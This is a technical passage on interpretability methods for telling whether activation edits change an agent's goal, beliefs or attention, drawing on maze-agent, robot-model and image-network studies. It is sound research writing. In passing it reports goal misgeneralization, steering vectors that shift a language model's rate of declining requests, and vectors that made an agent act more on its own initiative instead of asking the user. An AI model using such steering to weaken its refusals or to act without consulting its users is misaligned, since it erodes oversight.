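The shuffling shows that clamping did not only remove the agent's desire for one key. The clamp might have reduced every drive in the region to zero, which would be a gain edit. It might have added a repulsion from the region. Or it might have made the agent falsely believe that it had already collected whatever was there. Zero is close to the network's normal value in emptied regions, which somewhat favours the false-belief explanation.

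The agent wants all four of the objects tested, so all three explanations predict that it would go elsewhere. A better test would be a fork between two empty arms, one of them clamped. A multiplier of zero or a false belief that the clamped arm is empty would leave the agent choosing each arm half the time, while an added repulsion of 3 would cut visits to the clamped arm to about 5 percent. Changing the object can't distinguish the multiplier of zero from the false belief, since both reduce every drive to zero.

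The offset edits described earlier, which add one number to every activation in a layer, changed which object the agent sought. In one of the later layers, a positive offset led it to the green key and a negative one led it to the red key. Because the offset is the same at every location, it can't have worked by making one arm prominent.

One network can therefore support both a local edit whose effect doesn't depend on the object and a global edit that selects an object. The object swap can classify a particular edit, but it makes little sense to ask whether the network's activations as a whole represent places or goals.

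An edit can select an object without changing the agent's goal. Adding a positive number makes the activations resemble those of a later stage in the game, when the agent has the blue key and needs the green one. The agent may still follow the same key order but act as though it already had the blue key. If so, after taking the green key, it should go on to the red key without the blue one. If the edit had only made the agent prefer the green key, it should go back for the blue one.

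This account doesn't easily explain the negative offset. Subtracting should imitate an earlier stage, when the blue key comes first, but it led the agent to the red key. The thesis suggests there might be some kind of wraparound effect but leaves the question open. The layer also mattered, since the best offset in the first convolutional layer brought the agent to the gem 50 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent in the later layer.

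The thesis also tested an edit much like the one to channel 55. The researchers put the four objects at the ends of different arms, set one cell of one channel to a chosen value, and looked for values that drew the agent to the part of the maze matching that cell. The values that worked depended on the object. If that held at normal activation levels, it would be evidence against the edit simply adding attraction, which should work equally well for any object.

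Most of the successful edits, however, needed the abnormally large values mentioned earlier. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows in two language models that such successes can be misleading. In one model, steering vectors 77 times as large as the typical natural change produced 54 percent of the reference effect. In the other, vectors 26 times as large produced 82 percent. Vectors of natural size did almost nothing, so the large vectors worked without recreating the state that the models normally use for the task.

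The paper proposes that an edit changes a model's internal state only if later computations use the new value according to its meaning. In one experiment, the researchers changed a stored value, and the model applied the next operation to the new value. A similar test would be to check which key the Heist agent seeks after the green one.

Clamping is better evidence than the single-cell edits because zero lies within the normal range. But it shows only that an edit can keep the agent away from a place regardless of which object is there. An edit that attracts the agent to a place might depend more on the object. Most of the results come from one checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one point in training. Negative values marked unvisited regions at other checkpoints too, but individual channels changed roles, so the same 13 channels may not have the same effect at those checkpoints.

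*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports both attraction and repulsion in a different kind of agent, one given a goal state to reach. When the network's representation of a region closely resembled that of the goal, the agent went to the region even if a shorter path led straight to the goal. When the researchers made the resemblance weak, the agent went around the region. The region did not contain the goal, so this experiment has the same ambiguity as the maze heatmaps. The agent may have mistaken the region for its goal, or the resemblance may have added a pull toward it.

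### Deciding what counts as the same object

An object swap relies on the researcher and the agent sorting objects in the same way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there. The agent seemed to respond to colour more than shape.

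The picture-shrinking problem weakens this result because the agent could not see the red line about half the time. So Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the experiment in a simpler maze where both objects were always visible. They trained over 1,000 agents in all and tested them in more than 10 million runs. Most of the first 100 still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line.

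The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour. The picture consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow target through either grid, and nothing in its training favours one over the other. On a black background, the agents would respond to objects like this:

| Colour of the object | Grids with high values | Agent that uses red | Agent that uses green |
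|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Red, green | Pursues it | Pursues it |
| Red | Red | Pursues it | Ignores it |
| Green | Green | Ignores it | Pursues it |
| White | Red, green, blue | Pursues it | Pursues it |
| Blue | Blue | Ignores it | Ignores it |

Suppose an agent finds yellow cheese through the red grid, and an edit strengthens its goal of reaching the cheese. The edit affects only objects with high values in the red grid, but these include white blocks and red hazards, so it may increase the agent's attraction to them too. A researcher who tests only these three objects could therefore mistake it for a salience edit. Testing a blue or green block, which has low values in the red grid, would reveal the mistake.

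Varying colour and shape separately is safer. For the maze mouse, the objects could be yellow cheese, a yellow block, blue cheese and a blue block. Colour matters if the edit has an effect only with the yellow objects, and shape matters if it has an effect only with the cheese. An effect with all four would suggest that the edit works regardless of the object, but the agent might also be pursuing anything that stands out from the floor. Testing the edit on the empty square distinguishes these cases because nothing there stands out.

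The colour grids only partly explain which objects the agents prefer. An agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for only about 56 percent of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent liked the green line best, then the red line, then the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line, which is visible only in the red grid, and expected them to follow that grid. When the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, which both have high values in the red grid, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

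Brown and Young found the opposite tendency in their agents, where shape usually mattered more than colour. A cross was the most influential shape. Training on one feature could also change the value of another. When they trained an agent on one goal and then on a different one, it kept valuing features of the first. An object that gives no reward now may therefore still attract the agent because it was once a target or looks like one. Such an object would be a poor choice for the known but unwanted object.

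Evidence from one agent may not apply to another, even one trained the same way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Researchers should therefore measure the preferences of the exact network they plan to edit.

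## Moving the target object somewhere else

Relocation is the reverse of an object swap. The edit stays fixed while the target object moves. If the edit strengthened the agent's goal of getting the object, the agent should follow the object to its new location. If the edit acts on a place, its effect should stay at that place.

In the fork example with cheese at the edited location, an added attraction of 3 and a goal edit of the same size both raise the mouse's chance of going there from 0.88 to 0.99. If the cheese is moved to the other branch, the unedited mouse goes to the edited location with probability 0.12. Added attraction raises this to 0.73, while the goal edit lowers it to 0.01. The attraction score at the edited location is then +0.61 for added attraction and −0.11 for the goal edit.

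The other two models are a doubled response to whatever is at the edited location and a false belief that cheese is there. The doubled response has no effect once the cheese has gone, so the score is zero. The false belief stays at the edited location, as added attraction does. If the mouse also sees the real cheese on the other branch, the two pulls are equal and it goes each way half the time. Moving the cheese therefore separates edits that follow an object from edits tied to a place, but it can't distinguish a false belief about a place from an added pull toward it.

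The channel 55 edit evidently steers the mouse toward a particular place, since it often drew the mouse away from real cheese elsewhere in the maze. A later section covers how far the cheese vector still works after the cheese moves.

### Exchanging two objects

Robot researchers often move a target by swapping it with a second object. Suppose an apple is on the left of a table and a banana is on the right, and a robot is told to pick up the apple. An edit makes its arm go right instead. The robot may now be seeking the banana, the edit may be pulling the arm to the right, or the robot may represent the apple as being on the right. To find out which, the researchers swap the two objects, then apply the same edit with the same instruction.

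The table shows where the arm should go, assuming that each edit is strong enough to determine the outcome:

| Edit | Apple left, banana right | Banana left, apple right | Apple left, banana at the back, right side empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left | Right | Left |
| Robot seeks the banana | Right | Left | Back |
| Pull to the right | Right | Right | Right |
| Belief that the apple is on the right | Right | Right | Right |
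| Edit that works only in the first scene | Right | Right | Left |

The exchange alone can't show that the edit is tied to the right side. The apple is on the right in the second scene, so the arm would go there even if the edit had stopped working. The third arrangement removes this ambiguity by leaving the right side empty.

### Three edits to a robot model

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes in camera images, a written instruction and the state of the robot's joints, and outputs a short sequence of movements. It divides its input into tokens, such as patches of an image or pieces of a word. Each token has its own activations at every layer, and a mechanism called attention passes information between tokens. Anyone editing the model's activations therefore has to choose both a layer and a token.

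In October 2026, *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reported edits to one of these models, MolmoAct2, at three sites. The first was the instruction's noun at layer 3, which specifies what the robot should look for. The second was a group of 63 image tokens at layer 7, which indicate where each object appears. The third was a late token at layer 23, from which the model reads out where the arm should go.

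The researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table and asked for one of them. At each site, they copied in the activations from a run where the other object was the target (activation patching). This redirected the predicted movement to the other object at all three sites. They then looked for a few features that could reproduce most of the effect.

To find features, the researchers trained a second network to rebuild each activation vector x as a sum of a few learned parts. In a sparse autoencoder, the usual tool for this, each part is a fixed direction d_g multiplied by one number z_g, so x ≈ Σ z_g d_g. The study's preferred method, a block-sparse featurizer, gives each part, or block, three numbers and three directions, so one block can represent something that varies in several ways, such as a position in space. To make the comparison fair, both methods used 63 active numbers,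 arranged as 63 single features or 21 blocks.

The researchers ranked the features by how much they differed between the two targets. They added features to the edit until it reproduced at least 75 percent of the patching effect, then removed any it could do without. They tested the chosen features on 52 held-out comparisons of scene and instruction, with six noise seeds each, because the model generates its movements from random noise. They scored each edit by its recovery:

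R = 100 × (Δx_steer · Δx_patch) / |Δx_patch|²

Here Δx_steer is how far the edit shifts the endpoint of the predicted movement, and Δx_patch is how far full patching shifts it. A recovery of 100 percent means the edit moves the endpoint as far as patching does and in the same direction.

| Site | What changed in the held-out test | Blocks used, on average | Recovery with blocks | Recovery with sparse-autoencoder features |
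|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | The two objects exchanged places | 2.15 | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| Image tokens | The instruction named the other object | 20.40 | 84.6% | 97.3% |
| Action token | The objects were a new pair | 1.00 | 99.7% | 98.2% |

The second column matters most for relocation. Only the noun edit was tested with positions swapped, so the action token's 99.7 percent is not evidence that its effect follows an object.

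The noun edit followed the object. The researchers took features that redirected the robot from the banana to the apple in one layout and tested them with the two fruits swapped. An edit tied to one side of the table would have pushed the arm the wrong way, giving a recovery of zero or less. Recovery was 83.8 percent, so the predicted movement went most of the way toward the apple's new position.

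The image edit replaced features of the scene with those from the mirrored layout. MolmoAct2's image tokens come before the instruction and cannot attend to it, so the edit writes the same values whichever object the robot has to pick up. With the apple on the left and the banana on the right, the edited robot should go right for the apple and left for the banana. Neither a bias to the right nor a new goal of picking up the banana would produce both movements, so the 84.6 percent recovery is evidence that the edit changes where the robot represents the objects as being. If the objects swapped places and the edit used the same stored values, it should have no effect, because those values would match the real scene.

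The action edit added one fixed vector, and the researchers tested it on object pairs they had not used to find the vector. This test is closer to an object swap than to a relocation. If the vector represents a place, the arm should keep going there after the objects have moved.

A companion study, *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), provides evidence about this by patching whole activations. It treats the target location G as the result of looking up the requested object S in the scene layout V, so G = V(S). An edit could change S, V or G.

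The robot had the apple on its left and the banana on its right, and the instruction was to pick up the apple. The researchers copied in activations from a second run, in which the objects had swapped places and the instruction was to pick up the banana, so the target was on the left in both runs. If the copied activations represent the banana, the arm should go right, where the banana is in the current scene. If they represent the left side, the arm should still go left to the apple.

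Copying the noun's activations from an early layer redirected the arm to the banana on the right. At the later layers that supply most of the information for the robot's movements, copying the activations of all the text tokens shifted the path by at most 5 percent of the distance between the two possible paths. When the targets in the two runs were on different sides, the same patch shifted it by 42 to 88 percent. The text tokens at these layers therefore seem to encode a location, and an edit to them should keep sending the arm to that location even if the object moves.

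Copying early image tokens also sent the arm to the right, because they carried the swapped layout. The researchers could tell this effect from the noun's by keeping the scene the same and changing only the instruction. The image tokens in MolmoAct2 are then identical in both runs, so copying them has no effect, while copying the noun still redirects the arm.

The companion study used 13 pairs of objects and only two positions for each pair. It patched activations only at the start of a run, when both objects were in view, so it shows which object or place the robot initially selects, but not whether an edit keeps working once the arm starts to move.

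### Running the edit while the robot moves

The recovery figures describe a single prediction, which researchers call open loop. In closed loop, the robot moves, takes new pictures and predicts again until it finishes the task. The three-site study ran only the noun edit in closed loop. The instruction asked the robot to pick up one object and put it in a basket, and the edit redirected it to another object throughout the run. The study used three pairs of objects, with ten trials in each direction, or 60 trials for each kind of feature. The researchers randomized the positions of the objects and the basket in every trial.

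With block features, the robot chose the intended object in all 60 trials and completed the task in 93.3 percent. With sparse-autoencoder features, it chose the intended object in 88.3 percent and completed the task in 75.0 percent. In four of the seven wrong choices, the instruction named a towel and the edit should have sent the robot to a mouse. A wrong choice does not necessarily mean that the edit is tied to a place, because an edit that is too weak would also leave the robot choosing the object named in the instruction.

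The block features worked every time, which is strong evidence that the noun edit follows the object. An edit that steered the agent toward a fixed place would have led it to the right object only when the object happened to be there. The features were found using a shorter instruction that didn't mention a basket, but they also worked with a longer one.

The noun edit suits closed-loop tests because the word stays in the same place in the instruction throughout the task, regardless of the camera images. The image edit fills a fixed window of the picture with features from another scene, and those features are out of date as soon as the arm enters the window or an object moves. The action edit has a similar problem, since a vector that sends the arm toward the apple could interfere when the robot has to carry the apple to the basket. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering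 and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* concludes that reliable closed-loop versions would have to track moving image regions and adapt to the robot's changing state.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, give an example of a place-bound edit on a physical robot arm, using a different model, π0.5. They recorded activations from the part of the model that generates movements while the robot did one task, then wrote them back in at every step while the robot had the instruction for another. The arm did the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. With random edits of the same size, it did so in 1 of 48 trials.

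The researchers then moved the object from the recorded task 10 to 15 centimetres. The unedited robot went to the object's new location. The edited robot went to the old location in all 50 trials. It picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed its gripper on nothing.

This edit is clearly tied to a place, but it may not have made the place attractive or prominent. The activations came from late in the model and covered a whole run, so the edit may have replayed a movement instead. Starting the arm from a different position would help distinguish these explanations. If the edit pulls the arm toward the old place, the arm should get there by a new route. If the edit replays a movement, the arm would repeat the old motions and might miss.

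### Why following the object does not prove a new goal

The noun edit passed the relocation test, but the robot may not have acquired a new goal. It may still have been trying to follow the instruction while reading "apple" as "banana". That would be a belief edit, but the false belief would be about the instruction, not the scene. Both explanations predict that the arm will follow the banana wherever it is moved.

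The location of the edit within the model suggests that the robot misreads the word rather than gains a new goal. The researchers replaced features of the word itself, at an early layer, with those of the other word. Even for a robot that gets its goals from instructions, the two explanations predict different behaviour when the noun has another role in the sentence, such as naming a location. Suppose the instruction is to put the mouse next to the apple, and the edit changes "apple" to "banana". A robot that misreads the word should put the mouse next to the banana, but one that now wants bananas should pick up the banana.

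Telling the robot to avoid the apple could also distinguish a salience edit from a goal edit, but only if the unedited robot follows such instructions. When Grant, Zhao and Wang told π0.5 not to do a task in simulation, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

The effect of a salience edit can also move with an object if the edit makes a feature prominent instead of a location. For example, the effect of an edit that strengthens the response to anything yellow would move with a banana around the table. Swapping the banana for another object could reveal this.

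### When attention moves but the arm does not

The relocation test relies on the unedited agent following its target when the target moves. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that this can depend on the kind of move. They tested a version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. When they shifted the target by 10 centimetres, the robot followed it in 25 of 30 runs. When they swapped the target with another object, the robot did what the instruction required in only 3 of 30.

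They then combined the two changes by placing the wrong object near the target's usual position. In all nine runs, the arm followed the wrong object to its slightly shifted position. The robot had apparently learned to go to a familiar area and pick up what was there. Testing only the small shift would have suggested that it was following the object named in the instruction.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues measured attention inside π0.5 while this happened. Attention here means how much the model draws on each patch of the camera image when it processes the words that name the target. Across nine moved objects, the object's new place received 6.4 times as much attention as the average patch. When the instruction named a different object, the same place received only 1.3 times as much as the average patch.

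The attention moved with the target, but the arm usually went to the target's training place. In 200 runs where the target had swapped places with another object, the gripper first closed at the training place in 121 and on the moved target in 42. A researcher who predicted the arm's movement from the attention would therefore be wrong more often than right.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the attention had any effect on the arm. They blocked one of two routes from the instruction to the movement while leaving the images and the instruction unchanged. The first route goes through the image tokens, which take in the name and pass on information about the matching object. The second goes directly from the instruction to the tokens that generate the movement. To be cautious, they did not count successes in the two tasks where the target's new place was also a training place for other objects.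 On this stricter count, the unmodified robot reached the target in 29 of 200 runs.

| Route blocked | Reached the moved target | Closed at the training place |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 119 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 |
| Both | 4 | 86 |

The route through the image therefore helps the robot reach the moved target, while the direct route pulls it toward the target's old location. In the original scenes both routes lead to the same place, and the robot reached the target in 199 of 200 runs even with the direct route blocked. The two routes are not fully separate, because the instruction tokens in this model also take in information from the image. Still, their opposite effects would be hard to explain if the robot never used the attention.

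Zhang and colleagues used this to build a correction that does not change the model's weights. Let v be the movement the model predicts at each step of its calculation, v_g the part that depends on information passing from object names to image tokens, and v_d the part that depends on the direct route. The correction replaces v with v + 5v_g − v_d. On ten tasks with swapped objects, the robot closed its gripper on the target first in 52.6 percent of runs, up from 22.0 percent without the correction.

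The first part of this correction is a kind of gain. The original prediction already contains v_g once, so adding five more copies makes that component six times as strong. As the gain model predicts, this helps only if there is a useful signal to multiply. For the barbecue sauce, attention showed little preference for the right object, and the correction did not help. For the milk, successful reaches rose from 0 to 46 out of 50. The corrected robot follows the milk to its new place under the same instruction, so an edit's effect can follow an object without changing the goal.

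The opposite error is also possible, because an edit that changes the goal may not send the robot to the new target. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the tokens that generate the movement received an instruction for a second object, while the image tokens still received the original one. In a task involving orange juice, this sent the gripper to the second object's training location, where the object no longer was, in 16 of 50 runs, compared with none under the original instruction. The changed instruction had influenced the robot's choice, but through a location remembered from training.

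*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a related failure in robot models when the instruction changes. The models still contain recoverable information about the new target, but they often go for the original object. Their attention also tended to stay on the original object, unlike in π0.5, where it followed the instruction.

The researcher should therefore test the unedited robot first, asking for each object directly, moving it and recording how often the arm follows it. The moves should be large enough to affect the result. In a separate set of scenes where Zhang and colleagues left the old place empty, π0.5 reached every target moved less than 20 centimetres, 55 percent of those moved 20 to 30 centimetres and 24 percent of those moved farther.

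These results are the baseline for judging the edit. When the objects were swapped and the instruction named the target, π0.5 reached it in 42 of 200 runs (21 percent). An edit that perfectly replaced one request with another should do about as well. If the edited model reached the new target in 21 percent of runs and went to that object's training location in most of the others, the result would be consistent with a complete change of goal, even though the edit would seem to act mostly on location.

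## Changing the task

Changing the task can distinguish a false belief that the target is at the edited location from an added pull toward that location. Moving the target cannot do this, and swapping objects does not always do it. The researcher keeps the scene and the edit fixed and changes only the agent's instruction or reward. If the target is cheese and the new task gives the agent no use for it, the agent should stop responding to a false belief about where the cheese is but keep responding to an added pull.

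### Three tasks at one fork

Suppose the agent stands at a fork and must leave by one branch or the other. The test goes as follows:

1. Put a neutral block in the edited branch and leave the other branch empty.
2. Choose three tasks: fetch cheese, find a bell that is out of sight, and keep away from cheese.
3. Check the tasks on the unedited agent by putting real cheese in place of the block. The agent should approach the cheese when its task is to fetch it, ignore it when looking for the bell, and avoid it when its task is to keep away.
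4. Put the block back and measure how often the agent enters the edited branch in each task, with the edit and without it.
5. Repeat these measurements with real cheese in the branch.

Let the drive toward cheese be +2, 0 and −2 in the three tasks, and let the block have a drive of zero in all of them. With the block in the branch, the four models of an edit give these attraction scores:

| Edit | Fetch cheese | Find the bell | Keep away from cheese |
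|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, doubled | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Added attraction of 3 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Belief that cheese is there | +0.38 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| Goal edit, cheese raised by 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the agent has to avoid cheese, a negative score is the clearest sign of a false belief, because added attraction cannot make the score negative.

Neither gain nor the goal edit affects the block, so telling them apart requires real cheese. With real cheese, gain gives scores of +0.10, 0.00 and −0.10, while a goal edit that raises the drive for cheese in every task gives +0.11, +0.45 and +0.61. Added attraction would give the same scores as the goal edit, so the test also needs the block.

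An edit may also combine two effects. Suppose, using invented rates, that the unedited agent enters the block's branch in 50 percent of runs in every task. With the edit, it enters that branch in 90 percent of runs when fetching cheese, 70 percent when looking for the bell and 38 percent when avoiding cheese. In log-odds, the shifts are +2.20, +0.85 and −0.49.

A belief about cheese doesn't affect the search for the bell, so the +0.85 shift in that task comes from added attraction. Subtracting it from the other two shifts leaves +1.35 and −1.34, as we would expect if the agent also believed that the branch held cheese. Added attraction alone would have given 70 percent in all three tasks, and the belief alone would have given 79, 50 and 21 percent.

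Checking the tasks on the unedited agent is essential. The robot model π0.5, for example, usually ignored instructions not to do a task, so a false belief would attract it whether it was told to do the task or to avoid it. An object may also keep attracting an agent after it stops being the target, as happened with Brown and Young's maze agents. A later section describes how learned value can capture attention.

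### Which agents can take the test

This test can't be used on the maze mouse because nothing in its input sets the task. Training it on a new reward would change the weights that read channel 55, so the same edit might have a different effect.

A goal-conditioned agent is a better subject because it receives its goal as an input, which the researcher can change without changing the weights. With a robot model, the researcher can change the instruction, but this is useful only if the instruction affects what the robot does in the chosen scene. Grant and colleagues tested this by leaving the instruction blank. In one group of simulated tasks, the robot model OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96 percent of runs, compared with 99.2 percent normally. In another group, its success rate fell from 98.8 to 12 percent. In the first group, the robot might keep doing the same task even if the researcher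 changed the instruction.

For a single-task agent, the researcher can instead leave the network as it is and train a new readout, a small classifier that uses the edited layer's activations to answer an unrelated question. For the mouse, the question might be whether a particular square is a wall. An edit that makes the network represent cheese incorrectly should change answers about cheese but not about walls, while an edit that makes the place more prominent could affect both.

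The readout must use the edited activation. If it is linear and gives channel 55's cell a weight w, raising that cell from −0.2 to +5.5 changes the readout's log-odds by 5.7w. A readout for walls may have learned a weight near zero, in which case the edit would have almost no effect on the readout, even if it affected the rest of the network. A readout also has no goals, so it can show how an edit affects information about a place but not whether the place attracts the agent.

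### Feature gain in image networks

Vision researchers have used new readouts in this way for years. In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, Lindsay and Miller (2018) tested a theory of how attention works in the brain. They used VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They replaced its last layer with 20 classifiers, each of which reported whether one kind of object was present. Each test image was either two overlaid photographs or four arranged in a grid. Without any edit, the classifiers were right 64.4 percent of the time on the overlaid images and 55.6 percent on the grids. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

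The edit multiplied every activation in a feature map by 1 + βf, where f measures how much more strongly the map responds to the object the classifier detects than to other objects, and β sets the overall strength. Maps that respond more to other objects have a negative f, so the edit weakened them. At the last convolutional layer, accuracy rose by as much as 18.8 percentage points on the overlaid images and 22.8 on the grids. It also rose by up to 14.4 points when the classifiers detected stripes at a given angle instead of objects.

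At moderate strengths in the last layer, the edit helped most classifiers find many more of the objects, with only a few more false alarms. As the strength increased, false alarms rose until overall accuracy fell.

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for such changes. Let H be the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z the function that converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

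sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the classifier distinguishes the object's presence from its absence, and a low criterion means it outputs yes readily. Suppose an edit raises hits from 70 to 85 percent and false alarms from 30 to 50 percent. Sensitivity stays at about 1.05, while the criterion falls from 0 to −0.52, so the extra hits come entirely from the classifier outputting yes more often.

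Lindsay and Miller compared feature gain with spatial gain on a task in which the network reported whether stripes at a given angle were present in a given quarter of the image. Feature gain lowered the criterion more than spatial gain did, but raised sensitivity less. Feature gain therefore resembles a belief edit in one respect, because it makes the network more likely to report the object even when it is absent. A multiplier can do this because other objects share some of the target's features.

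Luo, Roads and Love (2020), in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same trade-off while keeping VGG-16's original 1,000 categories. They learned a multiplier for each of 512 feature maps in the middle of the network, with separate sets for 200 target categories and five strengths. They tested ordinary photographs, overlaid photographs and photographs that image networks often misclassify. In all three, stronger gain raised both hits and false alarms and lowered the criterion. Sensitivity was highest at a medium strength for ordinary and overlaid photographs, and at a higher strength for the often-misclassified ones.

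These experiments aren't a full task swap, because the researchers chose new multipliers for each target. Fox, Birman and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing one edit on many tasks, in *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*. They increased the gain in one quarter of the image by up to four times and tested the same edit with 20 classifiers, each for detecting a different kind of object.

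The measure was the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to an image with its object than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The median rose from 0.71 to 0.80. The edit also helped when the network had to choose which of two images had the object in a given quarter. Extra gain didn't help further when a readout already ignored the other three quarters. The edit seems to have worked by making one place count for more than the others, whatever the question, as a salience edit should.

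The same feature can require different edits in different tasks. Lindsay and Miller considered two questions about a pair of striped patches: whether stripes at a certain angle were present, and what colour those stripes were. They calculated which changes to the feature maps would most improve each answer, and the two sets of changes were unrelated or even slightly opposed. They proposed using this pair of tasks to learn how the brain sets its gains. If a neuron's gain depends only on which features it prefers, the gain should be the same in both tasks.

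### Giving robots and language models a new task

The closest experiment to a task swap in robot models is a simulation in which Grant and colleagues replayed one task's activations while the model received the scene and instruction for a second task. π0.5's movements resembled those of the first task more than those of the second in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes. The figure was 57.0 percent for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1 percent for SmolVLA, where 50 percent would mean no preference.

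π0.5's result looks like a pull that no instruction can change. But the edit replaced all the activations for the planned movements in two layers, at every step, and so may have overwritten whatever the new instruction had contributed. For a task swap to be informative, the task must still be able to influence the agent after the edit.

Researchers can add a small vector to a language model's activations and leave the rest unchanged. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, tested whether vectors calibrated in chat have the same effect when a model works as an agent. The main vectors changed how likely a model was to decline a request. Each request had the same wording in both settings. In chat the model replied directly, while as an agent it wrote out its thoughts, called a tool and read the result before answering.

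Pinto measured the vector's strength inside the network in three models and found it 0.83 to 1.16 times as strong in the agent as in chat. The vector's effect on behaviour varied much more. It was 2.00 times as large in the agent for Gemma-2-9B and 1.41 times as large for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.43 times as large for Yi-1.5-9B. For three other models, the estimates were between 1.14 and 1.26, too close to 1 to show that the effect changed.

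Pinto changed the setting but not the request, so a false belief would very likely have stayed relevant. Therefore, if an edit attracts the agent half as strongly after the task changes, that alone is weak evidence for a belief. It would be much stronger evidence if the effect reversed, so that the agent avoided the edited location when its task was to avoid the target.

A constant effect can also look larger or smaller depending on the baseline. Measuring effects in log-odds corrects for this, but the correction did not explain all of Pinto's results. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the prediction from a statistical model in which the setting changed only the baseline was 67 percentage points away from the observed rate.

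When Pinto added the agent's features one at a time in Qwen2.5-7B, the instructions to write in a format of thoughts, actions and observations accounted for essentially all the increase, and real tool results added nothing measurable. Anyone comparing two tasks should therefore keep the format and the length of the instructions as similar as possible.

### When the effect carries over for other reasons

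An edit can work in every task because it changes the agent's general behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports on 1,800 runs of a language-model agent with vectors for five traits, including autonomy, eagerness to use tools and deference. The unedited agent mostly asked the user for help. At their best settings, all three of these vectors, even the one for deference, made it ask less and act more on its own initiative. The paper's title calls this "one agency axis, not five traits". A researcher who tested only one of these vectors in several tasks could easily have named its effect too narrowly.

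*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from robots that follow directions such as "go down the hall". One model in the paper, AwareVLN, sometimes reasons in words before it moves. It did so in 12 percent of decisions with its usual camera but only 3 percent with a different one. Adding a vector for reasoning raised the rate to 20 percent at the lowest strength and 100 percent at the highest, while random vectors had no such effect.

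The researchers then tried the vector on a real robot in more than 40 trials, covering eight scenes and 12 instructions. The unedited robot succeeded in 37.2 percent of trials. When an operator judged that it had failed, the researchers switched on the edit, which brought the total to 74.4 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt, and the paper describes no comparison with a second attempt without the edit. If such attempts had succeeded as often as the first, the total would have been about 61 percent, although the trials that had already failed were probably harder than average.

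The vector worked across scenes and instructions, but it changed only whether the robot reasoned before acting, so it can't have made a place prominent. To show that an edit is tied to a place, a researcher must also move the edit to another cell and check that the agent's destination moves with it in every task.

Random edits of equal size help rule out simple disruption, but Pinto also used a more demanding control, a vector for wordiness scaled to harm the model's text predictions about as much as the main vector did. It did not reproduce the main vector's effect, changing the rate of declining by −6.9 percentage points in chat and +0.6 in the agent.

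Damage can also make a task swap misleading in another way. Suppose an edit gives the agent a false belief about cheese and also stops it from following instructions, so that it always tries to fetch cheese. The attraction score is +0.38 in all three tasks, and the false belief looks like added attraction. To check for this, the researcher can aim the edit at a distant part of the maze and put real cheese in a nearby branch. If the agent still approaches or avoids the real cheese as its task requires, it can still follow instructions.

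### When the effect disappears

A pull may fail to appear in a new task because that task does not use the edited activations. Even in a simple image network, Lindsay and Miller found that strengthening the early feature maps for an angle did not reliably strengthen the later maps for that angle. In the hearing study *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, networks with gains only in early or only in late layers matched human listeners less well than the full model, so the best place for an edit may differ between senses and tasks.

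A positive control can show whether the agent uses the edited layer in the new task. If the new task is to find a bell, the researcher can record the layer's activations in a scene with a visible bell and copy them into the test scene at the edited location. If the agent goes there, it uses information from that layer to find the bell. It may still ignore the channel changed in the original edit, so a useful next step would be to copy one channel at a time.

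When the vector is added can also matter. In Pinto's agent, adding it only before the first tool result reproduced 88 percent of the full effect, while adding it only afterwards had no effect. If an edit covers only part of the run, its effect could therefore be missed in a new task where the agent decides at a different moment.

The new task may also counteract the edit. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that makes the model call a tool. When the user asks for analysis, other features reduce the activation along this direction and make a call less likely. An edit along the direction would then have to overcome the effect of the request.

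Comparing log-odds helps as long as the effects of the task and the edit add. Suppose the new task lowers the log-odds of going to the edited location to −3 and the edit adds 3. The agent then goes there half the time, which could be mistaken for indifference, but without the edit it would have gone only 5 percent of the time. But if a later layer cuts off weak signals, as ReLU does, the edit might change nothing until it is strong enough to pass the threshold. Testing several edit strengths in each task would reveal such a threshold.

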